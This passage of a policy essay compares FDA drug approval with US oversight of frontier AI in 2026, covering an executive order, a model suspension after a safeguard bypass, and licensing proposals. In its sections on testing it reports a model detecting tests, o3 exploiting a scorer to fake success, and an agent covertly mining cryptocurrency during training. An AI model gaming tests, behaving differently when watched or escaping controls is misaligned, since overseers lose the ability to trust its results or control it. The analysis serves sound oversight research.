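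In 2007 Steven Nissen, who co-wrote the study of device recalls, and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, many of them unpublished. They drew on results that the drug's maker had put online after a legal settlement, and reported that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks by 43 percent. FDA added a strong warning that year and severely restricted the drug in 2010. In 2013, after independent experts re-examined a large trial and did not confirm the danger, FDA lifted most of the restrictions. The two outsiders forced FDA to look again at an important risk, but they may also have kept some patients from a drug that would have suited them.

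Citizen petitions provide more indirect evidence. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* covers 346 petitions from 2001 to 2013, including 130 about drugs and 77 about devices. FDA granted five in full and another 18 in part, with some real effect. It had given a final answer to only 204, and its decisions took about three years on average. This is weak evidence about comments on a pending application, because petitioners usually lack the trial data and often write about products already on sale. FDA also decides for itself whether petitioners are right, so a low success rate could mean that most petitions were poor or that FDA was reluctant to admit mistakes.

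Researchers could test public comment more directly with old applications. They could give outside statisticians and doctors the pre-approval files for a mix of drugs, some of which later received a boxed warning and some of which did not. FDA reviewers' memos would show which problems the agency had already found. If the outsiders regularly identified other problems that proved real, without raising many false alarms about the safe drugs, that would be good evidence for opening the files earlier. FDA would have to release the patient-level data, at least to the researchers.

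## Proposals for FDA-style approval of frontier AI, and what Washington did in 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies released a system widely. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in an outline for a law that September, but Congress did not pass a licensing law. President Joe Biden instead used an executive order to make some developers report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump repealed that order on the first day of his second term, as AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* recounts.

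The comparison with the FDA returned in 2026, after AI models became good at finding flaws in software. In April Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug".

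Trump was due to sign an order that month but called off the ceremony hours beforehand because he worried about slowing American companies down. The draft provided for a 90-day review, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), and the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. Neither version made review compulsory, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug without FDA's review, so Hassett's comparison did not fit even the draft.

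### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly concerns the cyber defence of government and critical infrastructure. Only section 3 deals with reviewing models. It gave a group of agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

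The NSA's Director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public.

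The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, though news reports usually describe them simply as 30 days before release.

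Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Section 5(c) prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so the order gives no right of appeal to a developer that thinks the NSA has wrongly classified its model.

The benchmarks are used to decide which models the government should look at, not whether a model is safe enough to release. Drug law defines which products need approval and also sets out what their sponsors must prove. The order has no equivalent of the second part, so a developer could learn that its model was covered and still not know what would satisfy the reviewers.

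The order is also narrower than most proposals for an "FDA for AI". It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Just Security defends starting with cybersecurity because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model exploits a software flaw. They have more trouble measuring how much a model would help a would-be bioterrorist.

### The June withdrawal

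On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic try to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

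Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

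Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the Amazon technique had exposed little. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published no technical findings that outsiders could compare with it.

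Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and said the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had prompted the department's ban, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

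On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100. Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained Fable the next day. He wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", and said publicly that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any requirement for approval.

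Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers for about two weeks.

The legal basis for the ban was doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but a foreigner who uses a model on an American server does not receive a copy of it, so lawyers disagree over whether anything has been exported. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive. It had lost a product it used, so it could probably show a concrete injury more easily than the doctors who challenged mifepristone.

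Politics may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government used its models. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but his main complaint is that the government had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim before acting on it.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and said the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

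The order did not require that secrecy, since it describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified. The White House could have published the procedure and kept the tests secret.

The government can publish what it tests for and still keep the tests secret. It has good reasons for secrecy, since published tests might reveal attack methods, and a developer could train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions it had already seen. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without seeing those methods.

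The secrecy also favoured large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of left- and right-leaning groups was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview the White House gave to industry. A company that has read the rules can prepare for the review while its model is still in training, but competitors that haven't read them have to guess. FDA's regulations, by contrast, are public, so even a small drug company can read them.

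On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor a company had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. Altman disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but the public could not tell what the reviewers had examined or concluded.

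No one appears to have reported that the framework was later published. Two other documents came out that autumn, but neither specifies what a developer must show about a covered model before release. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). In this one-page voluntary agreement, they promised internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that in October three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing.

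The government also became less open about its own testing. Days after Trump signed the June order, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November two former officials told AP that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. By then the centre had a new name that included "super intelligence" and no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, roughly what two drug companies pay FDA in application fees.

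### What developers could not learn

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. He wrote that even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a wide release, so it would say no every time a company asked. Ball noted that he was not speaking for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was under restriction when he wrote.

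The government soon said yes to both companies, so Ball was wrong about that. But it did so without publishing a standard, and the next developer could learn little from either decision. Ball's argument about cost also still applies. He said developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, an 18-day ban uses about a tenth of it.

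The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks FDA-style approval would be a bad way to govern AI, but judged the government's informal process worse. An established regulator must make technical decisions within powers that Congress has defined, and a company can challenge those decisions. Under the informal process, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the alleged flaw from the press.

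The episode suggests that taking part in the voluntary tests does not protect a developer. Anthropic says it had worked with government testers before the launch. Testers can spend weeks with a model, and another department can still restrict it three days after release. Because Anthropic had cooperated, Cato goes too far when it says the episode showed that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the tests.

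FDA also withholds a great deal, but it publishes the rules under which it makes decisions. The 2026 process had two parts, and they compare with drug review as follows:

| | FDA drug review | Voluntary framework | June export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for company data | Yes | Yes | Not the purpose |
| Public standard for passing | Yes, in statute and regulations | None published | None published |
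| Deadline | 180 days, or longer by agreement, plus published goals | Up to 30 days of access, with no published duty to decide | None published |
| Reasons given to the company | Detailed letter if FDA refuses | Assessments shared "as appropriate" | No specific concern in the first letter |
| Reasons given to the public | Action package after approval | No duty to publish any | Brief statements by officials |
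| Appeal | Hearing, then a federal appeals court | None in the order | Private negotiation, or an ordinary lawsuit |

The order therefore matched FDA on confidentiality and came close on timing, but it did not require a public standard or public reasons for decisions. The 30-day deadline is also weaker than it looks because, as De Mooy notes, the government has not said when the period starts, when officials can extend it or what happens when it ends. She wants developers to be free to release a model if time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

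That would be stricter on the government than current drug law is on the FDA. It would be closer to the rule before 1962, when a drug application could take effect if the FDA did not act.

The June ban was closer to pulling a drug from sale than to reviewing a new one. Under drug law, the Health Secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug poses an imminent hazard, but must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. Anthropic received its notice on a Friday evening, without the offer of a hearing.

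### Who could block a release

After the June ban, the heads of the leading AI companies broadly agreed that the government should oversee their models, but they disagreed about who should have the authority.

About a month after the shutdown, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body for AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator funded by the brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by the federal government. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most seats on its board. It would test the most advanced models for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. According to TechCentral, a South African news site, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day.

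At first, companies would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and the body could not block a release. Once its tests had proved reliable, Hassabis would require frontier models to pass them before deployment in the United States, wherever their developers were based. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted that the voluntary stage would achieve much, because similar international bodies had worked only when breaking their rules carried real penalties. Industry funding raises the same worry about capture as FDA's user fees, but the worry is greater here because a private body would make the decisions instead of federal officials.

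In a June essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for Congress to give a federal agency the power to block unsafe models. The agency would be modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the proposal closest to drug law. In a 6 October episode of the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he said companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe, as they must for a drug. FDA-style approval "seems like the very least we should have for AI", he said, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In November he told *The Guardian* that a company should have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that its model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have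 been better off never developing it'*.

Under Hinton's version, the developer would bear the burden of proof and the regulator would weigh benefits against risks, as FDA does. In the remarks these outlets reported, he did not say whether the regulator should keep the evidence secret or take public comments. Companies may also be unable to produce the statistical evidence he wants. He cited thalidomide as a warning against releasing a product first and suing later. The example supports his argument because FDA had not approved the drug for sale in the United States.

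Rasser also wants Congress to create a review agency, but he would put the burden of proof on the government. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency could hold a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

| Design | Who would judge the model | Who could block it |
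|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Nobody under the order itself |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body | Nobody at first; later the body, through compulsory tests |
| Amodei | Federal agency | The agency |
| Hinton | Federal regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| Rasser | Federal review agency | The agency, if it can justify an order |

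The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Under Hinton's proposal, an inconclusive result would keep a model off the market, while under Rasser's, the developer could still release it. Both proposals would need a way to deal with problems found after release, such as the one Amazon discovered. Hassabis would handle them through a managed process for fixing flaws, but his plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so Lutnick or a successor could still shut down a model that had passed every test.

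The White House showed little interest in mandatory approval. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". David Robinson, who had recently left a leading job on OpenAI's safety team, told AP in October that the voluntary accord was no substitute for "hard law".

### Bills in Congress

Congress had at least two relevant bills before it in August. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. According to De Mooy, the bill uses a training threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Developers can estimate that number before training, so they would know in advance whether the law applied. They cannot know this under the NSA's classified benchmark. But developers can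 also stay under the bill's threshold and improve the model afterwards with methods that need much less computing power.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious AI incident. As De Mooy describes the two bills, neither would make a developer wait for government approval before releasing a model.

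Neither seems to have become law by November, when AP still described the industry as one that the government largely trusted to regulate itself. The administration's next scheduled step is a report on AI's risks and opportunities from its new Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced the group on 4 October and gave it 120 days, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

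## Whether an AI safety case can be judged like a drug file

A government could copy the FDA's procedure and still make poor decisions about AI, because reviewers working in private can judge only what they can check. The evidence in a drug file comes mostly from controlled trials, which doctors and statisticians have been improving for decades. The tests behind an AI safety case are much newer, and an AI system can do far more things than a drug can.

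| | Drug file | AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One drug in stated doses and forms | A model, plus the safeguards, tools and instructions around it |
| Intended use | A named condition and group of patients | Often almost anything a user asks for |
| Standard of proof | Safe, with substantial evidence that it works | No agreed legal standard |
| Main evidence | Controlled trials in patients | Tests of dangerous abilities and attempts to defeat safeguards |
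| Raw data | Records of individual patients | Test transcripts, scoring software and the model itself |
| Reviewers | Government specialists in several disciplines | Mainly the developer's staff, with some government and private testers |
| Changes after approval | Major ones need FDA's agreement first | Frequent updates by the developer, and changes by customers |

### What approval regulation needs

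Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, has also examined whether the agency's model would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that the two parts of approval regulation, compulsory testing and the regulator's veto, reinforce each other.

A regulator that can refuse a product can also insist on how the firm tests it. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm needs to convince itself, so the firm runs more tests than it would on its own. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so even a rich company has a reason to behave well with the regulator that will judge its next drug. AI developers also depend heavily on their next model, so the same incentive could work on them.

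Approval works for drugs partly because FDA can identify the product and the company responsible for it, and knows when trials are under way. A company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret, because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must pay for it. It also helps that researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens. Finally, the industry is small enough for a regulator to watch, with help from hospitals and the medical profession.

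Carpenter and Ezell thought frontier AI met these conditions only in part. They thought the greatest obstacles were that a regulator would have trouble enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development and, perhaps more importantly, that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks on which drug approval depends. They did not rule out approval, since new policies or changes in the industry could supply what was missing.

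### The product and its intended use

The FDA approves a particular drug for particular patients. AI developers, and often their customers, can train a finished model on new data or connect it to software that lets it act on a computer. Either change can make the model more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

It would also have trouble combining evidence. Doctors can learn from thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule, but a failure in one modified version of a model may not occur in another. And the company that builds a service on someone else's model may make the riskiest choices without the expertise or the access to the developer's private information needed to test them.

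A label also does less to limit how people use a model than how they use a drug. Patients sometimes take an approved drug for a condition that isn't on the label, but a doctor normally has to prescribe it. A developer can forbid customers to use a model for cyberattacks, but it has to enforce that rule with its own safeguards and monitoring.

The AI Now Institute took a more favourable view of the FDA model, mainly for specific applications of AI. Software that screens job applicants, for example, has a stated purpose, so a reviewer can test whether it works and whom it harms. The institute thought the approach might be unworkable for the general-purpose models that such software is built on, because nobody can list all their possible harms in advance. For these models, it suggested borrowing from the way financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It also wanted developers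 to document their general-purpose models so that people could evaluate the applications built on them.

The AI Now Institute (2024) asked a group of experts whether the United States needed an FDA for AI, and many answered "No, at least not in that exact form". One lesson the institute drew from the FDA's history is that drug companies learned much more about how their products worked once they needed evidence to sell them. A frontier developer that had to pass a review would similarly have a reason to pay for better tests, even if early reviews were crude.

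But reviewing only applications would miss some of the most serious dangers. Someone who uses a general model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need an approved application.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, opposed licensing altogether. Its paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, published soon after the Senate hearing of May 2023, argues that AI is a general form of computing and that existing agencies already have the expertise to judge its use in transport, medicine or policing. The paper also argues that an agency with power over every use of AI would in effect regulate the whole economy, and that established companies could help write its rules and raise their rivals' costs.

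The objection about expertise is strong against a regulator for all AI, but much weaker against one that reviews a few frontier models for dangerous abilities. Testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws takes similar skills whether banks or game studios use it. The concern about capture applies to both kinds of regulator. With only a few frontier developers to oversee, an agency might come to depend on them for staff and technical advice.

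### Risks nobody has measured

An FDA reviewer checking whether a drug harms the liver knows which blood tests to examine and what usually happens to patients with bad results. Carpenter and Ezell describe two deeper kinds of uncertainty about frontier AI. In the first, people can list the possible harms but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, they cannot list the harms, because a more capable model may create a danger nobody has thought of.

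Developers often look for dangers by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators use, which share the weakness that testers mostly examine scenarios they have already imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

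Even a large sample of test requests may not show whether an AI model is safe. Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 dangerous requests, chosen at random, and it refuses them all. If real requests resembled the sample, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 1 in 1,000. But attackers reword a request until something works, and then they can share the wording with others, so real requests may not resemble a random sample. A drug's side effects don't adapt to its safeguards in this way.

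AI harms can also spread to people who never used the product. A government that refuses a dangerous drug can keep most of its own patients from taking it, even if a neighbouring country approves it. But if a model helps someone abroad release a pathogen or a destructive computer worm, the government that refused the model may not be able to protect its people. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think countries would need common requirements more for AI than for drugs.

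International competition does not necessarily make every regulator more lenient. European drug regulators once accepted weaker evidence than the FDA did, but later moved towards the American standard.

A regulator would also need to decide what counts as proof. The FDA often accepts a stand-in, such as tumour shrinkage, for the result patients care about, such as survival. AI testers also use stand-ins. They might measure whether a model can help with the separate steps of making a weapon, since nobody can ethically test the whole process. Researchers can later check whether tumour shrinkage predicted survival, but they couldn't properly check many AI measures without an actual attack.

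FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, often for the same patients. The AI Now Institute thinks AI policy has focused too much on harm and should also demand evidence of benefit. Weighing the two would be hard for a regulator of frontier AI, because millions of users may benefit while a rare disaster harms people who never used the system. R Street is right that no scientific test can determine how a regulator should rank competing values. FDA's reviewers also have to make such judgements, but they usually know much more about the size of the benefits and harms.

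### Tests that models recognise or exploit

In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell warned that training might encourage models to behave well in tests and differently in use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported evidence of this from a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of secret rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this recognition itself reduced the rule-breaking, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

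Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem. Patients who know they are receiving a treatment may report feeling better, but blinding largely prevents this. AI testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they have no equally reliable way to keep a model from recognising a test.

Tests can also become saturated, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer measures how capable they are. Saturation matters most when the developer's main argument is that its model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. A low score supports that argument, but a near-perfect score leaves it unsupported without showing whether the model could cause harm in the real world. The developer then has to rely on its safeguards or find a harder test.

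In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model could substantially help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as confidently as it had for earlier models. A regulator that followed FDA's rule that the applicant must resolve the doubt would have to refuse the model unless the safeguards were convincing.

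Results can also depend on how testers treat cheating. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that o3 had exploited flaws in the tests in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program, but its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated.

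Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 percent if the testers count cheating as success, 50 percent if they count it as failure, and about 63 percent if they leave out the attempts that involved cheating. An FDA statistician makes a similar choice about how to treat patients who drop out of a trial. A reviewer who sees only the developer's final percentage cannot know how much it depends on that choice, and may also miss the 20 attempts that are most worrying for safety.

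### Rerunning the developer's analysis

The closest equivalent to FDA's reanalysis would be to rescore the developer's test records under different rules. Reviewers would need the full transcript of every attempt, the instructions and tools the model received, and the scoring software. They would also need the abandoned tests, for the same reason that FDA requires sponsors to report abandoned trials. Carpenter and Ezell found that developers' documentation was inconsistent and that some might not record their internal tests in detail. A regulator would therefore have to set record-keeping rules well before it received the first application.

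A reviewer with access to an AI model can repeat many tests in hours or days and change the conditions each time. FDA's statisticians cannot do this with a phase 3 trial during their review, because repeating one would require hundreds of new patients and often several years.

Allowing more attempts could change a test's result considerably. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, and the developer reports that it usually fails. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Reviewers could also give the model better tools, train it further on the task, or switch off its safeguards to see what an attacker who defeated them might achieve.

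Reviewers would need more than a customer's access, because testers who can only send requests and read answers may miss what a model could do after further training. Carpenter and Ezell suggest giving red teams deeper access to study worst-case behaviour, and combining their work with interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model. Researchers were still finding out whether those methods worked well on large models. Reviewers would also have to confirm that they had received the version the developer planned to release, since a regulator might see every test of the original model and never learn about a modified one.

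Frontier developers employ many of the people who know how to do this work. The federal government's testing centre has a small budget, and the voluntary federal review is much shorter than FDA's. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of more than 60,000 bank examiners across American government agencies in 2022. Banks also file detailed financial data every quarter.

An AI regulator could review a few models a year with fewer than 60,000 people, but it would need specialists in cybersecurity and biology, as well as engineers who could run large models. It would have to pay them enough to leave the companies they would be judging. It could hire outside firms to do some of the testing, but a firm that relies on developers for future contracts may hesitate to criticise them.

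### Harm before release

Approval for sale would not cover every risk from an AI model. A failed drug usually goes unused and harms nobody, but a failed or unreleased model may still be dangerous if someone steals it. It can also cause harm while its developer is training or testing it.

Researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, described such a case at the end of 2025. During training, their AI agent ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. In October 2026, American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for agents that evade their operators' controls. These also cover training and testing, so the government no longer treats this as a problem only with released products.

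FDA oversight begins before a drug is ready for sale, since sponsors must apply to the agency before testing it in people. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to notify it before starting a very large training run or giving a powerful new agent access to the internet. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later modifications and the operation of certain data centres.

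The regulator would have to know the work was happening. The largest training runs need so much computing power that its suppliers could detect them, which would help as long as only a few developers could afford such runs. Cheaper methods of training and improving models would make secret work easier. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the government could quickly stop a well-known American company from offering a product. It would struggle much more to stop a foreign laboratory or recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

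### FDA's plan for generative AI devices

FDA is facing some of these problems with medical products. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, and FDA left open whether it already has the legal power to use the approaches described there. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), an article by lawyers, argues that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law.

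FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA's examples include software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which carries little risk, and software that advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital, which carries much more. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports both measures but wants FDA to refine them.

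The hardest question is how to test software that can receive an almost unlimited range of requests. FDA is considering an approach based on how medicine evaluates doctors. Examiners test a new doctor's knowledge and reasoning, and senior colleagues watch her work, rather than testing her on every patient she might meet. Standard tests would similarly measure the software's medical knowledge, safety and ability to recognise its limits. The sponsor would then confirm the results under realistic conditions.

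For some devices, confirmation might mean running the software alongside normal care without showing its answers to doctors or patients. For others, it might involve actors posing as patients or a full clinical study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA may let qualified outside organisations run some of the tests. According to Innolitics, FDA would expect the judges of the answers to be independent of both the sponsor and the model's developer, even if the judge is a language model.

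The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who passes a difficult test also has common sense, but a model may do very well on the same test and still make a mistake no doctor would make. Public tests may also have appeared in the model's training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. The FDA mentions both this problem and saturation.

FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file on how it built and tested the model, and device companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use and that each sponsor would still have to prove its own device safe and effective. The AI Now Institute also prefers judging applications, but it would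 require documentation of the general model. FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to provide this documentation voluntarily.

### Less certainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the original tests at intervals, have doctors review samples of the software's answers or watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the software and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics would benefit commercially from the change, but it is right that a study of one version doesn't cover later ones.

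R Street made a similar point against AI licensing in 2023. Companies may update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before anyone finished it. FDA partly addresses this problem for devices by letting a company agree in advance on a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it may make and how it will test them. The company then doesn't need a new application for each update. FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But a device company may not control every update, because another company may own the general model and change it.

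A regulator of frontier AI could use similar plans. A developer might be free to fix ordinary bugs but have to repeat the most important safety tests after giving a model new tools or substantially more training. This would address much of R Street's complaint about delay, if the regulator could tell small changes from dangerous ones in advance.

Relying on later monitoring makes sense only if companies do it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31 percent. FDA has less leverage once patients and doctors rely on a product. An AI regulator might have even less over a model that businesses had built into their own software.

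Monitoring works best when errors are frequent enough to notice and small enough to correct. If software drafts X-ray reports, doctors can check a sample and stop using it if its accuracy falls, which may be before many patients are harmed. Monitoring is much less useful against a single successful attack with a biological weapon, or against a model whose files are already on thousands of computers. For a model's everyday mistakes, a regulator could reasonably do as FDA does and accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward, but still demand strong evidence about catastrophic misuse before release.

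The FDA has little experience reviewing medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics points to one exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, but fixed rules control the treatment. The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and formal guidance may be years away.

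### Starting with lighter rules

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could work towards an approval system gradually. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. Congress added the requirements for safety and effectiveness later, as scientists learned how to run better trials. AI regulators could begin with registration, mandatory incident reports and standard tests, then use what they learned to decide whether approval would work.

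Some of this has happened since 2024. Government testers have examined several frontier models before release, and the FDA is working out how to test open-ended software. But the federal requirement to report some safety tests has ended, and the review that replaced it is voluntary. Better research has also revealed weaknesses in the tests, including that some models can recognise when they are being tested. A regulator would have to understand these weaknesses before it could rely on a passing score.

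Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious problem with learning gradually. Drug regulators learned partly from disasters that killed many people, but society could still recover and change the law. After the worst AI disasters, a government might not have that chance. This is a reason to require strong evidence early for the few abilities that could cause such a disaster, even while the tests for them are still imperfect.

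## How FDA's secrecy and public windows would work for an AI safety case

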